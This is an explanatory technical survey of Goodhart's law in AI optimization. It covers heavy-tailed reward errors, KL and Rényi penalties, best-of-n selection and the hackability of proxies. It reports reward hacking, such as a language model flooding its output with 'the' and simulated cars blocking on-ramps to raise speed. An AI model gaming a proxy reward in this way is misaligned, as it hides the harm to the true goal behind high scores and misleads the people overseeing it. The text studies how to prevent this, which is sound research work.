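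For the second experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and a KL target of 0.5 nats. They treated a reward model's score as the true goal and formed the proxy by adding a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. Later its answers contained a very large number of them, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues say that the result depends on the training settings and that not all heavy-tailed rewards would lead to it. Because they planted the flaw, the experiment doesn't show how often real reward models contain such flaws. Measurements of those models' tails address that question more directly.

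### Finite outputs and clipped rewards

Strictly speaking, no language model's reward has a heavy tail. A model with a limited context can produce only finitely many texts, so its reward has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if its values become large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over the range they cover.

The size of the rise depends heavily on how large errors can get. In the Pareto example, 0.0025 nats allowed a rise of at least 10, but only by using errors above 100,000. If no error could exceed 1,000, the same 0.0025 nats would allow a rise of only about 0.2, which is about three times what a standard normal error allows but hardly catastrophic. So the theorem is a warning about reward models that can give some outputs extremely high scores. The shape of the distribution among typical outputs matters much less.

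Developers can impose such a maximum by clipping the reward, which means replacing any score above a cap with the cap. When researchers train AI systems on Atari games, for example, they often clip each change in the score to between −1 and 1. Clipping rules out the KL loophole, but it has to apply to each output. Kwa and colleagues argue that if a developer instead limits the benefit from the average reward, for instance by passing the average through a function that levels off, near-optimal policies will have a V close to the baseline. Once the average is high enough, a policy can improve only by reducing the KL divergence, and the way to keep a high average with the least divergence is to have a few gigantic errors.

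But clipping doesn't guarantee a good result. All outputs that reach the cap receive the same score, so an optimizer under a weak KL penalty ends up sampling those outputs in their original proportions. This is threshold selection with the threshold at the cap. In the earlier table, clipping at 3 would leave average V at 1.28 no matter how hard we optimized, while clipping at 100 would leave it at 0.03. To set the cap well, the developer needs to know roughly where V peaks, which requires some way of measuring V.

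A cap can also misstate the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward should be its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one, though its owner cares about the difference.

### Penalties that charge more for rare extremes

If the KL penalty is too weak in the tail, developers could use a different one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares penalties in five environments where an AI can exploit a flawed reward. A penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows faster than KL when rare behavior becomes much more common, often preserved the true reward better than the KL penalty.

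Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a wider family called Rényi divergences. The divergence of order α between a new policy P and the starting policy Q is

D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where P/Q is the factor by which the new policy makes an output more or less likely, and the average runs over the outputs of the starting policy. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the χ² divergence.

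In the Pareto example, moving probability 0.01 beyond t = 1,000 makes those errors 10 million times more likely. The resulting KL divergence is at most 0.16 nats, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats. At t = 100,000, the KL divergence falls to 0.0025 nats and the Rényi divergence rises to 16.1, so a limit on Rényi divergence makes larger errors harder to exploit.

The optimal policy also changes. With order 2, it multiplies each output's starting probability by an amount proportional to how far the reward exceeds some cutoff, instead of by an exponential of the reward. Outputs below the cutoff get zero probability. Outputs with extreme rewards still gain probability, but the multiplier grows only linearly with the reward.

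Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits how far the average proxy reward can rise, if the reward's tail is no heavier than e^(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This condition covers many heavy tails but excludes lognormal and Pareto errors. For order 2, a finite variance is enough, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that any quantity's average can rise by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the χ² divergence. The Pareto error in the example has a finite variance, so a χ² limit of 0.0025 allows its average to rise by at most 0.043.

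They also show that under the same tail condition, the gain in proxy reward from best-of-n sampling grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), and they conclude that best-of-n does not suffer severe catastrophic Goodhart. But this bound limits only the proxy score, so it doesn't rule out optimization that fails to improve V. For example, an error with tail e^(−√t) satisfies their condition and is also subexponential. If V is normal and independent of the error, V returns to its baseline as selection gets harder, while the proxy score rises slowly.

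In their experiments, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the scores of a smaller reward model, and used the scores of a stronger reward model, which played no part in training, as a stand-in for V. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each training score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved further from its starting point. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and leveled off. The pattern was similar when they added heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards instead of raising them to a power.

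Raising scores to a power like this doesn't change how answers rank, so best-of-n sampling would have picked the same answers before and after. The collapse under KL came from the size of the scores, which a penalized optimizer weighs against the KL penalty but best-of-n ignores. So the same reward model can be safe to optimize with one method and unsafe with another, and a heavy tail in the reported scores isn't enough to tell which methods are safe.

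## Does the link between proxy and goal survive selection?

Every result so far in which the true value V keeps rising assumes that the error X is independent of V. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice. If so, a natural safeguard is to check whether the proxy score U and V are still correlated among the outcomes that pass selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang base their analysis on this check, measuring the correlation within the top fraction by proxy score as that fraction shrinks. But this correlation can fade while V keeps rising, and V can collapse under selection even if U and V were strongly correlated beforehand.

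### Why the correlation fades even when selection works

Suppose V and X are independent and both normal with variance 1, as in the coach's trial with as much luck as ability.

| Share kept | Correlation of U and V among those kept | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.71 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.25 | 2.38 |
| Top one in a million | 0.19 | 3.50 |

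An extra point of U still brings half a point of V on average, however high the score. The correlation between U and V falls among candidates above a high threshold because their scores bunch together just above it. The standard deviation of U is 1.41 among all candidates, 0.44 in the top 1% and 0.27 in the top millionth. Among candidates with the same score, the standard deviation of V stays at 0.71, so the differences in score become too small to explain much of the variation in V.

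El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that in the normal case this correlation goes to zero, but "extremely slowly". They consider selection essentially fine as long as the fraction kept is above roughly e^(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the goal. For a starting correlation of 0.9, this threshold is about 12%. But V rises at every stricter cutoff, so someone who cares about V has no reason to stop there.

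A zero correlation can also mean that V has stopped rising. In the exponential-error example from the previous section, the correlation among the selected is exactly zero once V levels off.

The sign of the correlation is more useful than its size. Let A(s) be the average V of outcomes with U ≥ s. Then

Cov(U, V | U ≥ t) = ∫ₜ^∞ P(U ≥ s | U ≥ t) · (A(s) − A(t)) ds.

The right-hand side adds up the changes in average V as the threshold rises further, weighting the change at each higher threshold s by the share of current survivors who would pass it. A positive correlation therefore means that stricter selection raises average V on balance, though it may lower the average at some thresholds.

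For the optimizer that maximizes E[U] − β·KL, the rate at which average V changes as 1/β increases is exactly the covariance of U and V among the outputs of the current policy. Loosening the penalty slightly therefore raises average V if that covariance is positive and lowers it if it is negative. The correlation under the starting policy only determines whether the first small step away from that policy raises average V.

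### When goal and error are jointly normal

In one family of cases, the first step settles all the others. Majka and El-Mhamdi let V and X be jointly normal, which allows them to be correlated. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance, with both averages zero. The covariance of U and V is a + c and the variance of U is a + b + 2c, so the average V at a given score u is

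E[V | U = u] = u · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Most outcomes above a high threshold m lie close to it, so E[V | U > m] is approximately m times the same fraction. This expectation grows without limit as m rises if a + c is positive, meaning that U and V were positively correlated before selection. The correlation among the selected outcomes still falls to zero, in proportion to 1/m. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign.

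They state the result for a goal with more variance than the error. This condition is sufficient for V to rise with U, because |c| is at most √(ab), which is then less than a, but it isn't necessary. With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −0.5, the starting correlation is only 0.17, and V still rises by a point for every 18 points of U. If c is −2, the starting correlation is −0.41, and V falls by a point for every 6 points of U. Anyone who measured the correlation in advance would know not to use that proxy.

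Error that depends on the goal is sometimes harmless. If U is half of V, the error is −V/2, which depends entirely on V, but selecting on U works as well as selecting on V. The formula gives a coefficient of 2 because each point of U corresponds to two points of V.

Majka and El-Mhamdi list positive covariance as bad for the expected goal but good for the correlation. They reach this result because they compare cases at the same threshold. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, raising the covariance c from 0 to 0.3 lowers the average V at a score of 3 from 2.0 to 1.86, because more of the score is error. But it also makes scores of 3 more common, and the average V among the top 1% of scores rises from 2.18 to 2.39.

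They conclude that when the goal and the error are both light-tailed, dependence between them does not change the nature of the Goodhart effect. Their proof covers only jointly normal variables, for which the spread of the error is the same at every level of V. The conclusion can fail when the spread varies with V.

### An unbiased, light-tailed error that ruins selection

Suppose the coach's trial measures most players perfectly, but weak players take wild long shots, and their scores are right on average but vary a lot from day to day. Let V be a player's ability, in standard deviations from the average player. Let the error X be normal with mean 0 and variance 4 for players with V below −1, and exactly 0 for everyone else.

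This proxy looks very good. It is exact for 84% of players and unbiased at every level of ability, its errors have thin tails, and its correlation with ability is 0.78. The last column of the table gives the average V expected if the variables were jointly normal with the same correlation.

| Threshold on U | Share kept | Weak players (V below −1) among those kept | Average V | Average V if jointly normal |
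|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% | 10% | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 23% | 1.52 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 0.35% | 61% | 0.46 | 2.35 |
| 4 | 0.057% | 94% | −1.01 | 2.75 |

Average V peaks at about 1.53 when the threshold is just below 2, then falls sharply. At a threshold of 4, the coach does worse than picking names at random, which would give an average of 0. About 3 players in 100,000 reach 4 by being four standard deviations above average. About 54 in 100,000 reach it by being weak players who have a very lucky trial. As the threshold rises further, nearly everyone who passes is a lucky weak player. The best of the weak players need the least luck, so average V eventually settles at −1.

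The stronger players' accuracy causes the damage here. If every player took wild shots, so that X had variance 4 at all levels of ability, the correlation would drop from 0.78 to 0.45. But the average V among players who pass a threshold of 4 would rise from −1.01 to 0.98, because strong players would sometimes get lucky too, and they need less luck to pass.

Kwa and colleagues give a related counterexample in a footnote to show that light tails and unbiasedness don't guarantee that V grows without limit. V is again standard normal, but the noise with variance 4 applies when V is between −1 and 1, and X is 0 otherwise. They state that average V tends to 0 as the threshold rises.

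As the threshold t rises, the average V of those who pass appears to approach 1. When t is high, a player in the noisy middle group with ability v passes with probability roughly proportional to e^(−(t−v)²/8). A player at V = 1 is therefore more likely to pass than one at V = 0 by a factor of about e^((2t−1)/8), which grows without limit. Players with V above t again become negligible, so those who pass cluster near V = 1, the top of the noisy group. Average V falls from 0.74 at a threshold of 1 to 0.32 at 4, then climbs to 0.57 at 10 and 0.77 at 20.

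Their point stands, since V stays bounded, but V ends with a reduced gain instead of returning to baseline. In the coach's example, the gain becomes a loss because the noisy players are the weak ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the general rule that, as optimization continues, V moves to the values at which the error has the thickest tail. This rule also explains their infinite case, described earlier.

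### When the worst outcomes have the largest errors

Majka and El-Mhamdi study a sharper version of this problem, with power-law errors. V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it can't fall below 0. The chance of a large error depends on V:

P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v · (x^k − 1)) for x ≥ 1.

With k = 3, the chance of an error above 10 is about 37% for an outcome with V = 0.001 and e^(−999) for an outcome with V = 1. Averaged over all outcomes, the error has a Pareto tail, exceeding x with probability x^(−k).

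As the threshold m rises, the average V of the selected outcomes falls toward its minimum of 0 instead of returning to its baseline of 1, as it would with an independent Pareto error. Among outcomes with X > x, the density of V is proportional to e^(−v·x^k), so their average V is x^(−k). When m is high, nearly all of U is error, so the average V of the selected outcomes is approximately m^(−k).

The collapse is hard to predict from milder selection. For k = 3, the starting correlation is 0.65, and keeping the top 1.2% raises average V from 1 to 3.6, because many high scores at that level still come from high V. Average V falls to 1.1 when only the top 0.11% is kept, and to 0.04 at the top 0.03%. A developer who tested the proxy only at the 1% level would have good reason to expect harder selection to help.

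Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that V falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, since m^(−k) shrinks faster for larger k. This surprising result depends on measuring optimization by the threshold. The share of outcomes that pass the threshold is also approximately m^(−k), so under strict enough selection the average V roughly equals the share kept, whatever k is. But a lighter tail delays the damage. V drops below the baseline once we keep fewer than about 3% of outcomes if k = 2, and fewer than about 0.1% if k = 3.

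### What a starting correlation can guarantee

The coach's trial and a jointly normal proxy can have the same initial correlation with the true goal and still give very different results under optimization. Any guarantee based on that correlation alone must therefore weaken as optimization moves further from the starting point. *Correlated Proxies* proves a guarantee of this kind.

Let r be the correlation of U and V under the starting policy, which must be positive. Let ΔU and ΔV be the changes in their averages after optimization, each measured in standard deviations under the starting policy. The distance moved is the χ² divergence from the previous section, which is the average of P/Q − 1 over the outcomes of the new policy. Then

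ΔV ≥ (1/r) · (ΔU − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The proof subtracts r times the standardized goal from the standardized proxy. This leaves the part of the proxy that the goal doesn't explain, which has variance 1 − r² under the starting policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz limit from the previous section then caps ΔU − r·ΔV at √((1 − r²)·χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem. The theorem requires finite variances and a new policy that produces only outcomes that were possible under the starting policy, but no assumptions about independence, bias or the shape of the tails.

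The theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain ΔU is greater than √((1 − r²)·χ²). Since ΔU can't exceed √χ², this means ΔU must be more than √(1 − r²) times the largest gain possible at that distance. That fraction is 14% for r = 0.99, 44% for r = 0.9 and 87% for r = 0.5.

For threshold selection that keeps a share α, χ² is 1/α − 1. Suppose proxy scores are normal and r is 0.9. If we keep the top 10%, √χ² is 3 and ΔU is 1.75, so the theorem guarantees a gain in V of at least 0.50 standard deviations. (With jointly normal variables, the true gain would be 1.58.) The theorem stops guaranteeing a gain at about the top 4%, and at the top 1% it guarantees only that any loss is at most 1.86 standard deviations. With r = 0.71, it stops guaranteeing a gain at about the top 21%. This happens at some point for any r below 1, because ΔU grows more slowly than √χ² as selection gets stricter.

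This makes the bound cautious. For the coach's trial, it guarantees a gain of 0.08 at a threshold of 0, which keeps 54% of players, and no gain at a threshold of 1, although V keeps rising until the threshold is almost 2. But a coach who knew only the correlation could not tell this trial from one where V peaks much earlier. The theorem's practical advantage is that estimating r requires checking V only on ordinary outcomes, where careful checking is most feasible.

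Gentle optimization is safe if the optimizer can freely reweight outcomes. Suppose a new policy multiplies each outcome's probability by 1 + εz, where z is the outcome's standardized proxy score and ε is small enough to keep every factor positive. Then √χ² and ΔU both equal ε, and V rises by r·ε. The theorem guarantees about 70% of that gain when r is 0.9.

Often the optimizer can't reweight freely. For example, a language model chooses its answers but not the questions. If U and V are correlated mainly because both are high on easy questions, that correlation doesn't help the model choose between answers. *Correlated Proxies* proves that for any r between 0 and 1, there are environments where some policy improves both U and V but the bound never rises above zero, and others where maximizing the bound gives the best possible policy for V.

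How distance is measured also matters. The theorem compares how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Developers usually penalize differences in the decisions made at each step. The two approaches are equivalent when a model gives a single answer to a question, but in longer tasks, small differences in each decision can add up. In the paper's example of a simulated insulin controller, the proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step makes decisions much like the original controller's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that for a very broad class of penalties on individual decisions, the penalized score can rise while V falls below the baseline.

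In all five of the paper's test environments, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under a reasonable starting policy, but optimizing the proxy without a penalty pushed the true reward below that policy's level. One environment is a traffic simulation where the goal is to reduce total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. The optimized self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely, and the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. Optimizing with the best of several strengths of χ² penalty instead raised it to −1,150. The results show that a good correlation under normal behavior is not enough to prevent such losses, but not how often they occur, because three of the five environments, including this one, came from earlier work on reward hacking.

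## How accurate must the proxy be, and over which outcomes?

In the traffic simulation, average speed failed as a proxy because the optimized cars drove in a way that ordinary traffic never does. This is extremal failure, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways it happens.

A proxy can be inaccurate because people learn too simple a relationship between it and the true goal from a limited range of cases. Suppose a farmer tries up to one unit of fertilizer per field, and the true gain in yield from x units is V = x − x²/20. The straight line U = x fits the trials to within 0.05, so the farmer adopts it as the proxy. Maximizing U means spreading as much fertilizer as possible. But the true gain peaks at 5 when x is 10, falls to 0 at 20, and is −15 at 30, where U is 30.

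The other is that the relationship itself changes. A wind gauge may be accurate up to the speed it was built for and read too low beyond that. Precise enough trials would have shown the farmer the curve, but no amount of data from light winds would show how the gauge behaves in a hurricane.

### Accuracy on every outcome

Suppose the proxy U differs from the goal V by at most ε on every outcome that the optimizer can reach. Let a be the outcome with the highest proxy score and b the outcome with the highest true value. Then

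V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because the proxy is accurate, and the middle step holds because a has the highest score. The regret, V(b) − V(a), is the true value lost by choosing a instead of the best available option. So the regret is at most 2ε, no matter how hard anyone optimizes.

The same argument works for policies, with or without a KL penalty, because averaging can't make the error larger than ε. It also covers partial optimization. If a policy scores higher on the proxy than an earlier one, its true value is at most 2ε lower. If the best outcome beats the baseline by more than 2ε, full optimization ends above the baseline.

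The condition is stricter than it needs to be. The same steps show that the regret is at most X(a) − X(b), the error on the chosen outcome minus the error on the best one. If the proxy is 100 points too high everywhere, the errors cancel and the regret is zero. Underrating a poor outcome does no harm either. A developer could therefore give every unfamiliar outcome a very low score, which would make the proxy very inaccurate but hard to exploit. But if the best outcome is unfamiliar, the optimizer will miss it.

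Small errors in the proxy add up in long tasks. If an agent earns reward at every step and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ below 1, then an error of at most ε per step can total ε/(1 − γ) over the whole task. The regret can then reach 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε for γ = 0.99.

The main difficulty is keeping the proxy accurate over every outcome that the optimizer can reach. Some research on planning under uncertainty assumes a fixed limit on the gap between proxy and true reward. *Correlated Proxies* rejects this assumption for realistic cases of reward hacking, where the gap can be arbitrarily large in some situations.

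### Accuracy on average

Developers can more easily measure the average error over the starting policy's outputs. Suppose the average size of this error, E|X|, is ε, and we use best-of-n sampling. If the winner isn't truly the best of the n draws, its regret relative to the best draw is at most |X| for the winner plus |X| for the best draw. That is no more than the sum of |X| over all n draws, which has expected value nε. So the expected regret is at most nε, compared with 2ε for a proxy whose error is at most ε on every output.

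The factor n appears because best-of-n sampling can make an outcome up to n times as likely. An outcome can be selected only if it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it at least once in n samples is at most n times its starting probability. If the proxy's errors are concentrated on a few rare outcomes, selection can therefore make those outcomes up to n times as common.

For example, suppose 999 answers in 1,000 are correct and worth 1, and the proxy scores them at exactly 1. The other answer is worth 0, but the proxy scores it slightly above 1. The average error ε is about 0.001. The average true value of the selected answer is 0.990 after best-of-10, 0.905 after best-of-100, 0.37 after best-of-1,000 and 0.007 after best-of-5,000. The loss from best-of-n is close to nε until nε gets near 1.

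For an optimizer with a KL penalty, the corresponding factor is at most e^(R/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest proxy scores. When R = 1, this bound is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Whether a low average error is enough depends on the probability of the rarest reachable outcome. If every reachable outcome has a starting probability of at least p, then the errors on a and b contribute at least p·(|X(a)| + |X(b)|) to the average, so the regret is at most ε/p. For a fixed starting policy, a small enough average error guarantees a small regret. But for any nonzero average error, however small, some starting policy makes the overrated outcome so rare that the regret is enormous. A language model gives almost any particular long answer a minute probability, so ε/p is too large to be a useful bound.

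Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a similar result for the KL-penalized optimizer. Their setting is a developer who trains a model on a cheap score, such as another language model's grade. They measure regret by the penalized objective E[V] − β·KL, compared with what the developer would get by optimizing V directly. The regret is at most

C · Var(X)/(2β).

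Var(X) is the variance of the error over the outputs the developer had experts label. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of an output's probability under an optimized policy to its probability among the labeled outputs. This maximum is over all outputs and all policies that result from optimizing U, V or any weighted average of the two.

Their example is a model that nearly always gives a good answer, worth 0, but occasionally gives a bad one, worth −1, which the proxy overrates. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are bad, and the proxy scores bad answers 1 and good answers 0. The proxy's mean squared error is then only 0.004. Optimizing the proxy with β = 1 raises the share of bad answers to only 0.3%, but β = 0.1 raises it to 96%.

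Labeling more of the model's ordinary outputs is an inefficient way to fix this. Suppose there are 1,000 bad answers, and each appears on average once in a million outputs. After a million labels, about 370 of the bad answers would still be unlabeled. If the developer can correct only labeled answers, the optimizer could still find the rest. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose sampling each output in proportion to the highest probability it could have after optimization under any plausible version of the true reward. In this example, about 20,000 labels chosen this way would cover all 1,000 bad answers with 95% probability.

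Their method assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the proxy, something they concede developers usually can't verify. Still, in their experiments on clinical notes and sycophantic answers, it reduced reward hacking, while correcting the proxy on ordinary outputs did not. The proxy needs to be accurate on the outputs that optimization will make common.

### Three answers

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a question. An answer's true value is the probability that it is acceptable. Its proxy score is 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature, which the third answer has a lot of.

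| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the starting policy, the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.88. The proxy correctly scores the first answer above the second, and those two make up 98% of outputs. Its only serious mistake is to score the rare third answer highest, 0.02 above the first.

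Best-of-n sampling selects the third answer whenever it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^n. It selects the second only if all n draws are the second answer, which happens with probability 0.49^n. Otherwise it selects the first.

| n | Chance that the third answer wins | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.808 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.808 |
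| 19 | 32% | 0.741 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.466 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.400 |

Light selection mainly removes the second answer, which raises the average true value. By n = 4 little of that answer is left, and further selection mainly replaces the first answer with the third. The average true value falls below the baseline at n = 19.

With a KL penalty, the average true value also rises and then falls as the penalty weakens. It peaks at about 0.86 when β is near 0.035 and drops below the baseline when β is about 0.008. Gans shows that it approaches 0.4 as the penalty goes to zero.

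The guarantee for uniformly accurate proxies holds here, but it is too weak to help. The proxy underrates the first answer by 0.28 and overrates the third by 0.24, so the regret can be as high as 0.52. The actual regret is 0.5.

The damage from extreme optimization depends on the true value of the top-scoring answer, which can't be determined from the proxy scores. Suppose the third answer has a true value of −10 and a starting probability of one in a million, the other two are equally likely, and all the proxy scores are unchanged. The expected true value is then 0.75 at baseline. Best-of-1,000 raises it to 0.89, which looks like a clear success, but best-of-a-million lowers it to about −6, and the limit is −10.

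The result can be as bad as the worst outcome that the proxy overrates enough to rank first. Someone who doesn't know where the errors are has to allow for the worst outcome that the optimizer can reach. If that outcome is tolerable, the damage is limited whatever the proxy's errors are.

### Proxies that never reverse a preference

A developer might want a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimization, even if it is imprecise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such proxies exist. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. If no change of policy does this, the proxy is unhackable.

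Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in the rooms' values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the kitchen alone is better than cleaning the other two rooms, but the proxy ranks it lower.

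This works only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability, and the proxy again ignores the kitchen. One policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, so its proxy reward and true reward are both 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, so its proxy reward is 0.9 and its true reward is 1.9. The proxy now ranks the first policy higher, even though the second has the higher true reward.

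Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A policy's expected reward is the reward for each action in each situation times how often the policy takes that action there, summed over all situations and actions. Each reward function is therefore a direction in the space of these frequencies. If the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, apart from differences that no policy can affect, then some small change in behavior raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other.

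When the available policies include every small variation on some randomized policy, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. The same is true if we consider only policies that score nearly the best possible on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. This result applies to environments with finitely many situations and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

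For a finite list of policies, they state that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, the condition fails. If the true reward prefers one of them, a proxy that agrees gives the same ranking as the true reward, a proxy that disagrees is hackable, and a proxy that rates them equally is uninformative.

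The same paper studies agents that plan with an imperfect model of how the world works. Here the world model is the proxy, and the paper calls it exploitable if it reverses the true order of some pair of policies. Exploitability is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward on finite sets don't guarantee an unexploitable world model. But if one tolerates reversals up to a given size, the model is safe within some planning horizon.

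Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem doesn't show that optimizing them is unsafe, because a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, no matter how small the loss or how unlikely an optimizer is to encounter it. For example, the cleaning robot's proxy is hackable once the robot can randomize. But a robot that fully optimizes it always cleans the attic and the bedroom, for a true reward of at least 2, whereas one that cleans each room half the time gets 1.5.

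They acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, because it counts behavior with low proxy reward and high true reward, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. Their example is that a robot won't solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest a version that ignores reversals in which the true reward falls by less than some tolerance. A proxy whose expected reward is within ε of the true one for every policy would satisfy this version with a tolerance of 2ε.

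### Why true value can rise and then fall

The directions in Skalse and colleagues' proof also help explain why a proxy often works at first. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies the set of action frequencies that policies can produce. This set is a solid with flat faces, and its corners come from policies that never randomize. Optimizing a proxy means moving through the solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

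Suppose a call center wants its staff to be thorough and to answer many calls. Let x be thoroughness and y the calls answered per hour, both measured as changes from today, and let the true goal be V = 2x + y. Managers reward only calls, so the proxy is U = y. Staff have enough slack to take one extra call per hour without being less thorough. After that, each further call lowers thoroughness by two units, and staff can take at most two extra calls per hour.

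At first x stays at 0 while y and V both rise from 0 to 1. Then staff reach the boundary of what is possible and can raise U only by moving along it. When y reaches 2, x and V have both fallen to −2. If the staff had used their slack for thoroughness instead, V would have been 4.

In general, if the proxy and true reward directions are less than 90 degrees apart and optimization starts inside the solid, the true reward rises until the path meets a face and has to turn. The true reward then falls if the new path is more than 90 degrees from the true reward direction, which is more likely the further apart the two reward directions are. Each turn also makes the path less efficient at raising the proxy, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues.

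Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimizing a proxy raises the true reward at first and then lowers it. They used small simulated environments, including grid worlds and randomly generated decision problems, and made each proxy by mixing the true reward with an unrelated random reward in varying proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure depends on their choice of proxies and environments, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. It also includes cases where the true reward dropped from its peak but stayed well above its starting level.

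The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop optimizing. Suppose we know the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ. A step at angle φ to the proxy's direction raises the true reward if φ + θ is below 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ is greater than sin θ. Cos φ is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, as a share of the most any direction could give. It only falls along the path, so we can stop the first time it drops below sin θ.

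In the call center, the goal is 63 degrees from the proxy, so sin θ is 0.89. Cos φ is 1 while the staff use their slack, but it is 0.45 along the boundary. Because 0.45 is less than 0.89, the rule stops optimization at the boundary, where V is 1. If the managers knew that the proxy was within 26 degrees of the goal, they could safely continue along the boundary.

In the experiments, early stopping prevented every decline but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops optimization as soon as performance on any goal within the angle θ of the proxy might start to fall, even though performance on most of those goals would still be rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

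The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on θ. If the limit is too low, the decline can be as large as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments of the true reward. Those judgments would have to cover unusual situations as well as common ones, because the angle depends on the proxy's errors in every situation a policy can reach, including those the starting policy almost never visits.

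## What happens when pursuing the proxy changes the world it was measuring?

A high barometer reading usually means fair weather, so someone who sails only when the reading is high will get better days than someone who picks days at random. The sailor is only selecting among days that would have happened anyway. Turning the needle by hand doesn't improve the weather. This is causal failure, because turning the needle breaks the link that made the reading useful. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) tests whether off-the-shelf learning algorithms can handle a barometer problem of this kind.

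### Cause, effect or common cause

How intervening on the proxy affects the goal depends on why the two are correlated. In the table, C, X and Y are independent. Each has variance 1, as does whichever of U and V comes first in the causal chain.

| Why U and V are correlated | Model | Rise in V per point of U, when selecting | Rise in V per point of U, when raising U directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy causes the goal | V = U + Y | 1 | 1 |
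| The goal causes the proxy | U = V + X | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both have a common cause C | U = C + X, V = C + Y | 0.5 | 0 |

If U is hours of practice and V is skill, more practice produces more skill. If U is pupils' test scores and V is what they know, pupils with higher scores know more, but a teacher who alters the scores doesn't increase what the pupils know. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

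When the proxy and the goal share a common cause C, one can also intervene on C. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains general test-taking skills, which raises pupils' scores on two different tests. The pupils now differ less in those skills, so a score on one test predicts the other less well. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the overall outcome needn't be worse than before, though pushing further on the same measure may achieve less.

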